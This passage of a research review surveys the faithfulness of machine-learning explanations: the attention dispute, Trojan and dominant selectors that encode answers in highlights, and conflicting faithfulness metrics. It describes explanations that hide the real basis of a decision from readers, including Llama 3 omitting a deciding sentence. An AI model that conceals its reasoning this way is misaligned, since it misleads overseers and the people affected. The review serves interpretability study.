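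The linearity assumption fails for the lender's original card, where a short history and high utilization count only in combination. It also fails for the planted shortcut that depends on word order. Swapping the two inserted words reverses the label, and coloring both words cannot show that their order matters. Tests that delete the highlighted words and check how the output changes also rely on the assumption. A later section gives their formulas.

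### The dispute over attention

The longest argument about these assumptions was about attention. A network with attention gives the words in a text weights that add up to 1, and computes its answer from the weighted average of the words' internal representations. Many researchers took the weights as an explanation because they are part of the computation and easy to display as a heat map.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explained predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both expectations mainly on LSTMs, in tasks that included classifying reviews, news and hospital records, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

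Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated orders. The average was 0.37 for long movie reviews, so the two rankings put just over two-thirds of word pairs in the same order. It was about 0.1 for posts about hockey and baseball. Correlations between attention and the effect of deleting each word were similar or lower in most tasks. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 for both the reviews and the posts. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM caused the low correlations, because its representation of each word also contains information about neighboring words.

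To test the second expectation, they kept the trained network fixed and replaced only the weights. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the output. They then searched, separately for each text, for the most different weights that had almost no effect:

maximize JSD(α′, α) such that |f(α′) − f(α)| ≤ 0.01,

where α are the original weights, α′ the replacements, and f the predicted probability in a two-class task. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical weights and at most about 0.69, which it reaches when the two sets of weights have no word in common. For many texts the search came close to the maximum. In one scathing review, the network had put most weight on "waste" and gave the review a 1% chance of being positive. With most of the weight on "was", it still gave 1%. Jain and Wallace concluded that pointing to "waste" as the reason was misleading.

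They also acknowledged that gradients are not the correct answer either, that the network might never produce the replacement weights itself, and that a prediction may have several acceptable explanations.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They accepted the correlations but objected to the replacement weights. The network computes its weights with parameters that it learned together with all its others, so detaching the weights from those parameters removes the connection that made them a candidate explanation. The search also had too much freedom, because an average movie review in the data has 179 words, and many different sets of 179 weights are bound to combine into the same single number. They added that showing another explanation exists does not make the original one false.

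Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests for LSTMs. The simplest was to set all attention weights to the same value and see whether the network got worse. If the network doesn't need attention, there is no point in asking what attention explains. On two sets of news texts the network got only slightly worse, and on one of them its F1 score fell from 0.964 to 0.960. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of cases that should be flagged and are.) They dropped these sets, although Jain and Wallace had used them as evidence.

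Next they trained the same network eight times from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary without any adversary. The weights varied little on short movie reviews, but on hospital records of patients without diabetes they varied so much that the large differences Jain and Wallace had found there looked less impressive.

They also gave the LSTM's weights to a much simpler network that sees each word in isolation. If the weights identify useful words, the simple network should benefit. Finally, they trained complete adversarial models, each of which had to imitate the original's predictions on a whole dataset with different weights, by minimizing

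|difference in predictions| − λ × (divergence between the weights),

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on different weights. The table gives F1 scores for the original network, and for the simple network guided by the original's weights or an adversary's.

| Dataset | Network with learned weights | Network with equal weights | Simple network, learned weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
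|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia records | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short movie reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long movie reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On long reviews, one adversary matched the original's F1 score and differed from its predicted probabilities by only 0.014 on average, although their weights diverged by 0.405. But for most datasets, changing the weights this much made the imitation less accurate than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested, and the simple network performed poorly with the adversaries' weights on every dataset except anemia.

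Jacovi and Goldberg attribute the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace relied on the most extreme form of the prediction assumption. They found that with the same input and nearly the same output, the explanation could still be completely different. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the model assumption, so they accepted only a complete second model with the same predictions as a counterexample.

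Neither assumption settles the question. Jain and Wallace showed that the last step of the network would have given the same answer with other weights, but the network did not use those weights. A trained adversary uses its own weights, but it is a different model, like the second sorting program, and its weights may correctly describe its own computation. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) makes the related objection that a large divergence could mean the adversary has found either an alternative explanation or a deceptive one, and that nobody can tell which without knowing the acceptable explanations for the data.

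The test with the simple network has a different weakness. It shows that the LSTM's weights pick out words informative about the label, but words marked by a careful human reader who knows nothing about the LSTM might pass it too. The test therefore measures whether the weights are useful to another model more than whether they are faithful to the LSTM.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention is an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. In their view, neither paper's results count against using attention for plausible explanations, but researchers who want the one true account of a model should be wary. AIhub's summary of their work, *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), cautions against a single verdict for all models. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*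 (2022) supports this caution, reporting that attempts to train adversaries for question answering and for inference between sentences failed to produce different weights.

### Is strict faithfulness a "unicorn"?

By 2020, researchers had used counterexamples to show that one explanation method after another was unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this to continue indefinitely. They argued that an explanation loses information because it approximates the model's process, so for some inputs it must deviate from what the model did. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that researchers would probably never find.

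Jacovi and Goldberg appeal to the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, some pigeons must share one. With four yes-or-no features there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible decision rules, but only 2⁴ = 16 ways to choose which of an applicant's features to highlight, so many different rules must share a highlight. But a shared highlight can be true of every rule that shares it. The argument therefore proves only that explanations are incomplete, as does Rudin's argument that they must be wrong.

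A simplified explanation can be exact at its own level of detail. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand for a puzzle with four shapes. The algorithm checks whether the first two shapes match and whether the last two match, then compares the two answers. To test whether the network works this way, they ran it on one input but replaced the neurons that should hold the first answer with their values from another input. If the first pair matches in only one of the two inputs, the algorithm's final answer flips, and the network's must flip too. The network's output matched the algorithm's for every such replacement, across all combinations of the 81 inputs.

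This does not make strict faithfulness likely in practice, because Geiger and colleagues chose the weights to fit the algorithm. When they instead trained the same kind of network on the puzzle, they could not tell from its weights whether it used the algorithm. They had to search for a mathematical rotation of the network's internal activity before the algorithm matched.

### Measuring degrees of faithfulness

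Jacovi and Goldberg proposed replacing the yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness with degrees, so that researchers could say when an explanation is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful. They suggested measuring faithfulness separately for each model and task, since a method may work for movie reviews and fail for question answering. They also suggested measuring it for each region of inputs, or even each single input, so that people can rely on an explanation where it is faithful. They left the formal definitions to others.

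Bastings and colleagues grade faithfulness in the first way, separately for each network, dataset and type of shortcut. Jain and Wallace had already found an example of the second, in which faithfulness varies between inputs to the same network. In the diabetes records, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction for patients whom the network identified as diabetic, which depended on a few telling words, but not for the others. Attention may therefore explain one of the network's two answers reasonably well and the other poorly.

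Geiger and colleagues offer the most general definition so far, in which the test on the hand-built network gives a percentage instead of a pass or fail. If a network agrees with the proposed algorithm in 930 of 1,000 replacements, the explanation scores 93%. The researcher must choose which replacements to try and how often, how to measure agreement, and how to combine the results. Geiger and colleagues deliberately leave these choices open because an explanation may need to be perfect for safety-critical inputs and only roughly right elsewhere.

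More recent work takes the same approach. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) scores an explanation together with a map of which parts of the network correspond to which parts of the explanation, so the same explanation can score well with one map and badly with another. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees, and counts a check only if the explanation could have failed it. But the formal tools have not produced an agreed measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers still assess faithfulness through proxies with different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

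A score also does not show whether an explanation is faithful enough. If the lender's explanation fails in 7% of tests, the failures may be spread evenly over all applicants, or they may all involve applicants from one postal code. An auditor could accept scattered failures, but concentrated ones would hide the discrimination she is looking for.

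## When a faithful explanation still misleads its reader

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete", although they had helped to define it earlier the same year. They had found explanations, in the form of highlighted words in a text, that met the accepted standard of faithfulness and still gave readers a wrong idea of the model.

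### Highlights that are faithful by construction

To guarantee a faithful highlight, researchers split the model in two. A selector reads the whole text x and produces a mask h, which has a 1 for every word it keeps and a 0 for every word it drops. A predictor then receives only the kept words and gives the answer:

answer = predictor(h ⊙ x), where h = selector(x)

Here h ⊙ x is the text with the dropped words blanked out. In this design, called select-predict, if the selector keeps only "dull" and "predictable" from a movie review, the predictor receives only those two words. Researchers accept the highlighted words as a faithful explanation because they are provably the predictor's only input.

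Such a highlight could help someone dispute a decision by objecting that the model ignored a relevant passage, or that the marked passage doesn't justify the answer. It could also help a developer tell whether an error came from picking the wrong words or from drawing the wrong conclusion from the right ones. But both uses assume that the selector only selects words and that the predictor's answer depends on what those words say, and the design doesn't enforce either assumption.

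### Answers coded in the marks

Because the selector reads the whole text, it can compute the answer itself and encode it in its choice of words to mark. It could mark words in the first half of every positive review and in the second half of every negative one. The predictor could then get the answer from the position of the marks, regardless of what the words mean. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, meaning one that carries information in a way its reader would not expect. The selector could also use the number of marked words, or their type, such as commas for one class and periods for another. Or it could mark words that indicate the class for every class but one, so that the predictor infers the remaining class when the highlight has no such words.

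To test whether existing models allow such codes, Jacovi and Goldberg trained separate classifiers to predict a model's decision without reading its highlighted words. One kind of classifier saw only the mask, and another saw only the length of the highlighted text and counts of features such as commas, dashes and capital letters. The table gives their accuracy in percent for two select-predict models. The selector and predictor learn together in the model that Lei and colleagues proposed in 2016, and one after the other in FRESH, which the four opponents in the attention dispute designed together.

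| Dataset | Guessing | Mask alone, Lei | Mask alone, FRESH | Counts, full text | Counts, Lei highlight | Counts, FRESH highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB movie reviews | 50 | 69.11 | 54.23 | 51.22 | 57.83 | 52.46 |
| AG News | 25 | 41.4 | 35.35 | 41.39 | 46.83 | 43.29 |
| Electronics reviews | 50 | 60.75 | 58.38 | 56.41 | 60.4 | 57.7 |

Someone who knew only which positions the Lei model had marked could recover its decision on more than two-thirds of the movie reviews. But on a three-class task about medical evidence, the marked positions predicted the model's decision only 33.45% of the time, compared with 33.33% for guessing. The counts add less than they seem to, because on AG News even counts from the full text predicted the decision 41.39% of the time.

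Jacovi and Goldberg say that these results show the predictor isn't guaranteed to ignore the hidden signal, but don't prove that it uses it. A selector that isn't encoding the answer could produce the same results. For example, if people who dislike a film tend to say so in the opening line and people who like it save their praise for the end, a selector that just marks the words stating the verdict will produce a mask whose positions predict the answer. A more direct test would keep the marked positions, replace the words in them, and check whether the predictor's answer stayed the same.

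### A selector that settles the answer first

A highlight can also mislead when the predictor does rely on the marked words. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a movie review, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short," which a model wrongly classifies as negative. In the training data, "Iran" is associated with negative reviews even more strongly than "disappointed" is, and the model would classify the review as positive if "Hawaii" replaced "Iran". But the selector has also learned to imitate human highlights, and people would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so it marks "disappointed". Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector.

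Some invented numbers show why the predictor learns to rely on the selector's marks. Suppose 1,000 training reviews contain "disappointed", but only 600 of them are negative, because many people write "not disappointed". Of the 1,000, 200 also mention Iran, and 180 of those are negative. If the selector marks "disappointed" only in the 200 reviews that mention Iran, the predictor learns that a marked "disappointed" means a negative review 90% of the time, although the word alone justifies only 60% confidence. The other 30 percentage points come from "Iran", which is never marked for the reader.

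Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned this gap into a definition. An explanation encodes the answer if, for more than a negligible share of inputs,

P(answer | these words appear and the selector chose them) ≠ P(answer | these words appear).

In the example, the left side is 90% and the right side is 60%. The definition also covers Trojan codes, because a comma that carries no information about a film can become very informative once a selector has selected it.

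The right side suggests a way to catch the problem. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) score explanations with a separate predictor that estimates the answer from any part of the input, so it never learns patterns in the selector's choices. It would give "disappointed" 60%. However, the check is not reliable. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations that passed it even though they were built purely to encode the predicted label in movie reviews.

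Encoding also occurs when nobody has trained a selector. Puli and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3 short reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and another for the movie. A second sentence either left the adjectives as they were or told the reader to swap them. They asked the model for all the words on which the selection depended. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 marked the adjective that described the movie but left out the second sentence, although that sentence determined which adjective applied to the movie.

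### Faithful to the predictor or to the whole system?

Jacovi and Goldberg grant that these highlights are faithful, since the predictor received no other input. But Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) call much the same thing "unambiguously unfaithful" in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*.

One study examined select-predict networks for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. In its simplest task, a graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, so their presence reveals nothing about the answer. Yet a selector can count the red and blue nodes, then pass the predictor only the violet node for positive graphs and only the green one for the rest. The predictor will always be right, but the explanation will never include a red or blue node.

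Azzolin and colleagues could produce such explanations deliberately, but they also appeared in ordinary training when the team favored small explanations. One network classified 98.9% of the colored graphs correctly while highlighting green and violet nodes. Another highlighted background pixels in images of handwritten digits. But one network highlighted emotional words in movie reviews, as one would hope. Existing tests of faithfulness were erratic, and one rejected no more than 3% of the deliberately misleading explanations on the colored graphs but 99% on the digits.

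The two verdicts concern different parts of the same system. The predictor used only the green node, but the system as a whole did not. One could therefore keep the plain notion of faithfulness, apply it to the whole path from input to answer, and count every Trojan and dominant selector as unfaithful without consulting readers.

This is the best objection to Jacovi and Goldberg's diagnosis, but it isn't decisive, because a highlight is a set of marks with no stated meaning. A developer may correctly take the marks to mean "these words reached the predictor", while a customer wrongly takes them to mean "these words are why". Calling the highlight unfaithful requires choosing the customer's reading, and Shanklin and colleagues ask what justifies such a choice.

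### What readers take a highlight to claim

Jacovi and Goldberg borrowed their answer from social science. People explain behavior through causal attribution, saying which events led to it, and through social attribution, ascribing an intention to it, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". They ascribe intentions even to things that have none. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, participants ascribed emotions and aims to moving geometric shapes. Someone who sees translation software repeatedly render "doctor" as a man may conclude that it "believes" all doctors are men. Jacovi and Goldberg do something similar when they write that the model in the Iran example has an incentive to "lie".

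Under the revised definition, an explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the causes of the decision. It is also aligned if the model works the way people who see the explanation think it does. What people expect depends on the task and their purpose. The definition also covers explanations other than highlights. For example, some networks assemble a chain of named building blocks for each question, and the chain serves as the explanation. If a block named "count" does not count, the chain lists the steps correctly but still misleads anyone who reads the names.

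Jacovi and Goldberg listed eight claims that a highlight might express. A reader could reasonably infer six of them. These six form two overlapping groups, depending on whether the reader takes the highlight as a summary made before any decision or as evidence for a decision already made.

| The marked text ... | As a summary | As evidence |
|---|---|---|
| supports the decision | | ✓ |
| was selected after the decision | | ✓ |
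| is sufficient for the decision | ✓ | ✓ |
| was selected irrespective of the decision | ✓ | |
| was selected before the decision | ✓ | |
| includes all the information behind the decision | ✓ | |

The other two claims are that the predictor can work from the pattern of marks alone, and that the marked text explains nothing. Hardly any reader would assume either, but both can be true of a select-predict model.

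Select-predict guarantees none of the six reasonable claims. When it works as intended, the model selects text before making its decision, so the selected text can't be read as evidence for that decision. When the selector settles the answer first, the process becomes predict-select-predict, and the selected text can't be read as a summary either. A selector that knew nothing about the task could produce true summaries, but Jacovi and Goldberg knew of no model that used one. Summarizing also reduces accuracy. On IMDB, three select-predict models made between 13% and 22% more errors than comparable models that read the full text.

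### Predict first, then select and verify

Jacovi and Goldberg proposed to change the order:

1. The predictor reads the full text and gives its answer.
2. The selector marks some of the words.
3. The predictor reads only the marked words, and the highlight counts only if the answer is the same.

This procedure is called predict-select-verify. It guarantees only the three claims in the evidence column. The predictor makes its decision from the full text before the selector runs, so the selector can't influence the decision and accuracy doesn't suffer.

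The verification depends on how the predictor handles a text that is mostly blanks. Jacovi and Goldberg used BERT, which learns by filling in blanked words, and trained it further on randomly highlighted texts. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) shows that a model trained without blanks responds to them in ways that depend largely on accidents, such as its random starting values. Adding blanked texts to the training lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across six datasets.

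Even with a well-trained predictor, the guarantee is weak. Suppose the full review gets a negative answer because of the word "Iran", but "disappointed" alone would also get one. The selector may then mark "disappointed", and the highlight passes. Similarly, a lender could deny an application because of the postal code but cite a missed payment, if the missed payment alone would also lead to denial. The notice would cite real, verified evidence and leave out the actual reason. Jacovi and Goldberg can reply that evidence need not be complete, but a rejected applicant has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

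A highlight can also pass a test of faithfulness and still be useless to the reader. In a long, mixed review of a book holder, the single word "nice" would probably support a positive verdict, but Jacovi and Goldberg concede that highlighting it is hardly useful. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) similarly argues that a part of a graph that merely reproduces the prediction can be a counter-intuitive explanation.

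To get more informative evidence, they let the user ask why the model chose one class rather than another. The user marks words that seem to support the other class. If the predictor's output confirms this, a search finds the smallest addition that restores the original answer. They tried an automatic version on a news story headed "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit", which their model had classified as science and technology instead of business. Without the headline, the model classified it correctly. Adding back "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" was enough to restore the error. Listing every smallest addition in this way might also reveal "Iran", which a single verified highlight may not.

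### Does plausibility come back in?

Jacovi and Goldberg reject requiring explanations to be plausible, although this would be an obvious remedy for Trojan explanations, which look odd. People explain things to teach, assign blame or persuade, among other purposes, but someone who asks why a model gave an answer wants to understand the process, not to be persuaded that the answer is right. Once she understands the steps, she can judge for herself whether they make sense. An explanation designed to persuade would also make the model's errors look justified. Experiments by Azzolin and colleagues support this position. They trained networks whose explanations closely matched what people considered correct but omitted attributes that the networks also relied on.

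In the review about Iran, marking "Iran" as evidence would be aligned, although nobody would find it a good reason to call the review negative. Marking "disappointed" is convincing but misaligned for a reader who expects the true reason.

Jacovi and Goldberg count a highlight as a Trojan if users find its link between words and labels arbitrary. This test works less well for punctuation. Suppose a model really does call a review positive if its first character is a quotation mark and negative if it isn't, and the highlight always marks that first character. A developer would be glad to know this, but Jacovi and Goldberg would have to reject the highlight for looking wrong, which is a complaint about plausibility. Under Puli and colleagues' definition, by contrast, the highlight encodes nothing, because it marks the same position in every review, and knowing that this position was chosen adds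 nothing to what the character itself reveals.

Researchers often require highlights to be short and consecutive, or about as long as those that people make. Jacovi and Goldberg see these rules as informal attempts at alignment, since they make a highlight more like the summary that readers expect. The same rules also make the highlight look more like a person's reasons, and so more convincing.

A larger gap is that Jacovi and Goldberg did not ask any readers what they expected. They came up with the eight claims themselves. Hase and colleagues, who applied the idea of social misalignment to feature attributions, also decided for themselves what a typical person would expect.

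Later experiments show that readers can misread a display even when its meaning is spelled out. In the user studies of *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), laypeople saw displays of how important each word had been to a model and rated that importance. Their ratings also depended on the length of the word and the sentence, and on how many displays they had already seen. Correcting the display could compensate for the effects of word length and repetition. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found the effect of word length again with Wikipedia texts, even when the displayed values were random. These studies measured how important people thought a word was, so they don't establish which of the eight claims people would have endorsed.

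One could also correct the reader's assumptions instead of the model. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, divide an explanation into evidence, such as a set of attention weights, and an interpretation, which is a hypothesis about the role of that evidence in the model. They warn that ascribing intentions to the model may lead people to a plausible but unfaithful hypothesis, and they want testable hypotheses. This suits developers, who can learn what the evidence means and check their interpretations. A lender can't train every applicant to do this, so for loan notices it makes more sense to start from what applicants will assume.

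*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) goes further in judging explanations by their effect on the reader. An explanation succeeds if the model's later behavior does not contradict the reader's resulting picture of the model. On this account, faithfulness is useful but not necessary. Suppose a highlight marks "Mexican" in the positive restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" One reader may assume that the model responds to the country, and another that it responds to the type of food. Whoever is wrong will find out when they see how the model handles "Best Indian" or "Best fish", and can then revise their picture.

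This standard is stricter than plausibility, since a convincing explanation fails as soon as the model does something the explanation rules out. But it is weaker than faithfulness, because someone who mistakes one of the two sorting programs from the previous section for the other will never find a contradiction if she sees only the sorted lists.

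## Why measures of faithfulness rank the same explanations differently

People who judge an explanation only by how faithful it is to the model can still reach opposite verdicts. Most faithfulness tests change the input and measure how the model's score responds, but they differ in what they change and in which response counts as good.

DeYoung and colleagues proposed comprehensiveness and sufficiency in 2020 for highlights in texts. Yeh and colleagues had proposed infidelity for feature attributions a year earlier. Shanklin and colleagues define the three in a common notation:

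comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here x is the input, and s is the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of the predicted class. R is the set of features that the explanation names. If the model depends on these features, removing them should lower the score a lot, so high comprehensiveness is good. If they are enough to support the output, keeping only them should hardly lower the score, so a low sufficiency value is good.

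In the third formula, φ is the list of attributions and I is a list of amounts to subtract from the features. Multiplying each attribution by its amount and adding the results gives φ · I, the fall in the score predicted from the attributions. The square brackets contain the actual fall. The researcher averages the squared difference between the predicted and actual falls over changes drawn from a distribution they choose, and a low result is good.

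Shanklin and colleagues call two measures rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They proved that every pair of the three measures is rank-non-equivalent by constructing a four-feature model and three attributions, each of which ranks first on a different measure. Adding a feature never lowers that model's score, so the reversals don't depend on erratic behavior. But the definition requires only one reversal, so the proof doesn't establish how often reversals happen in practice.

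### Two notices for one applicant

The lender's original card is simple enough to check by hand. It adds 4 to the log-odds of default for a short history combined with high utilization, 3 for a delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. If an applicant with none of these marks scores 0, the denied applicant scores 9.5 by having all four. Removing a factor means giving the applicant a clean record on it.

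Suppose the notice has room for two reasons. This example comes from Shanklin and colleagues. The removal and retention sums below apply their formulas to it, but are not taken from their work.

| Notice | Score without the named factors | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Score with only the named factors | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
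| Utilization, delinquency | 2.5 | 7 | 3 | 6.5 |

The notice that lists utilization and delinquency scores better on comprehensiveness, while the notice that lists delinquency and inquiries scores better on sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues used probabilities instead of log-odds, but converting to probabilities would not change either ranking, because higher log-odds always mean a higher probability.

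Utilization causes the reversal. Removing it breaks up the combination and takes away all 4 points, but keeping it without the short history preserves none of them. If every factor added its own points, both measures would rank the explanations the same way, because the points lost by removing some factors would equal the points retained by keeping only those factors. The rankings conflict when the linearity assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg described fails.

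The Wells Fargo researchers proposed an attribution method that uses Shapley values. It starts from a reference applicant, here the one with no marks, and switches the factors one at a time to the denied applicant's values, in every possible order. Each factor's share is the average of what it adds. A delinquency always adds 3 and inquiries always add 2.5. High utilization adds 4 if the short history has already switched and 0 if it hasn't. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so utilization's share is 2. The short history also gets 2, and the four shares add up to 9.5. A two-reason notice based on the largest shares lists delinquency and inquiries, the same notice that ranks first on sufficiency.

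Infidelity can give a third answer, which depends on the changes the researcher chooses. If the researcher removes one factor at a time, the score falls by 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. An attribution with exactly these numbers has an infidelity of 0, whereas the Shapley shares have an infidelity of (2² + 2² + 0 + 0)/4 = 2. Yet the two largest numbers in the first attribution belong to short history and utilization, and a notice naming those two has a comprehensiveness of only 4, the lowest of any pair. Removing all four factors at once reverses the infidelity ranking, because the score falls by 9.5, which is exactly the sum of the Shapley shares, while the first attribution's numbers add up to 13.5.

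### What the explanation claims

To compare such measures, Shanklin and colleagues describe each one by three choices: which altered inputs the researcher compares with the original, what counts as success in each comparison, and how to combine the results. They reconstructed eight measures in this way, including these six:

| Measure | Altered inputs | Success | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | changes from a chosen distribution | the attributions predict the change in score | average |
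| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features replaced, all of one size | sets with larger attributions cause larger falls | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | named features removed | the score falls | one comparison |
| PGI (prediction gap on important features) | top-ranked features disturbed | the score changes in either direction | average |
| Sufficiency | only named features kept | the score stays high | one comparison |
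| PGU (prediction gap on unimportant features) | all other features disturbed | the score stays the same | average |

Small differences in these choices can affect how explanations rank. If removing a feature makes a denial more certain, the explanation's score rises under PGI and falls under comprehensiveness.

Shanklin and colleagues then consider three possible reasons why measures disagree. Researchers may have rival concepts of faithfulness. They may share an incomplete concept and fill in the details differently. Or they may be trying to measure exactly the same thing and making different errors. Such errors may partly explain why two classifiers in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) agreed in only 73.1% of cases when judging the same written reasoning by language models.

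Shanklin and colleagues argue that the second reason best explains the disagreement among the measures they reconstructed. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of features alone does not make one. The notice "utilization, delinquency" could mean that the denial depends on these factors or that they are enough to support it. Requiring accuracy doesn't determine which reading to use, so the choice has to depend on the explanation's purpose. In Jacovi and Goldberg's idea of aligned faithfulness, the claim also depends on more than the explanation itself, but they focus on what readers assume, whereas Shanklin and colleagues ask what justifies attributing a particular claim to it.

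Measures of faithfulness can define different quantities and still be imperfect signs of the same thing. A doctor, for example, can estimate body fat from the thickness of a skinfold or from the body's electrical resistance, and either estimate can be wrong even if she measures the skinfold or the resistance precisely. Shanklin and colleagues argue that because their scheme reproduces each measure's rankings exactly, the measures differ in what they define and not in how well they compute it. That doesn't rule out measurement error, since a measure can compute its own quantity exactly and still be an imperfect sign of faithfulness.

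The loan example shows more clearly that measurement error cannot be the cause of the disagreement, because anyone can read the whole model and all the sums are exact. Removing utilization and delinquency lowers the score by 7, and delinquency and inquiries retain 5.5 of the 9.5 points on their own.

Rival concepts of faithfulness are harder to rule out. Shanklin and colleagues find that all eight measures use the model's scores as their standard of accuracy. But their scheme admits only measures that use the model through its scores on the original and altered inputs, so every measure in it had to share that standard. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness by the process that produced the output. The two sorting programs described earlier always give the same output, so no measure in the scheme could distinguish a correct description of one from a correct description of the other. A researcher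 who cares about that difference has a different concept of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to measures of attributions and highlights, and within that limit their argument succeeds.

### Testing the measures

Some measures may also fail to measure anything well. Researchers have tested for this by checking whether measures agree with one another, give worthless explanations poor scores, and reproduce a ranking known in advance.

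In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes and explained its answers on 10,000 test images with four attribution methods. As a baseline they added an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using the network. One of their measures replaces up to 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels, starting with the ones the explanation ranks highest, and records how far the network's confidence falls. A variant starts with the lowest-ranked pixels, so the confidence should fall as little as possible.

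The two variants reversed the rankings. When the highest-ranked pixels were replaced first, either SHAP or a method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient scored best, depending on the replacement color. When the lowest-ranked pixels were replaced first, the gradient method scored worst and the edge detector was among the best. Tomsett and colleagues give a plausible reason for the edge detector's success. It ranks large patches of even color lowest, and replacing those with the average color removes little that the network needs. Its good score therefore reflects a property of photographs rather than anything about the network.

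Tomsett and colleagues also asked whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's α,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. Low consistency does not by itself discredit a measure, because one method may really be more faithful for a frog and another for a truck. Disagreement about the same set of explanations is harder to excuse. A measure that changes one pixel at a time had correlations of only 0.00 to 0.34 with the measure that removes the highest-ranked pixels first. Even when the order of removal stayed the same and only the replacement color changed, the correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.77. Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one set of images,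 and present their results as proof that measures can be unreliable, not that they always are.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) ranks four explanations of a network's prediction for the movie review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME came last on sufficiency but first on a measure based on the number of words one has to delete, in order of importance, before the prediction flips. A method that deletes each word in turn to see how much it matters had the opposite ranks.

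To decide which measures to trust, Chan and colleagues defined a measure's diagnosticity as the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher:

D(F) = P(F ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v)

Nobody can be sure which of two explanations is more faithful, so the study paired the output of a real explanation method, u, with random numbers, v. It used 8,000 such pairs for each of three text collections and two kinds of network. The table shows percentages averaged over the collections.

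| Measure | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.69 | 75.53 |
| Sufficiency | 73.60 | 75.14 |
| Share of words deleted before the decision flips | 67.62 | 64.04 |
| Whether deleting the top word flips the decision | 8.07 | 10.47 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best of the six measures tested, but about a quarter of the time even they failed to rank the real explanation above random numbers. The last measure did badly mostly because it produced ties, since deleting one word rarely changes a decision. Chan and colleagues recommend always using comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

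This recommendation has two problems. First, some of the methods that supplied the "faithful" explanations work by deleting words and recording how the score changes. That is close to what comprehensiveness measures, and the similarity partly explains its success. Second, diagnosticity can expose a useless measure, but it can't settle a conflict between two good ones. In the loan example, both notices are far better than random ones, and the measures still rank them differently.

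The percentages also vary between studies. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports diagnosticities of 39% for a normalized version of comprehensiveness and 35% for sufficiency, both below the 50% expected by chance. Versions that account for the size of each word's attribution reached 53% and 46%. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to written explanations. It edits facts inside a language model instead of using random numbers, which gives researchers better grounds for saying which explanation is faithful.

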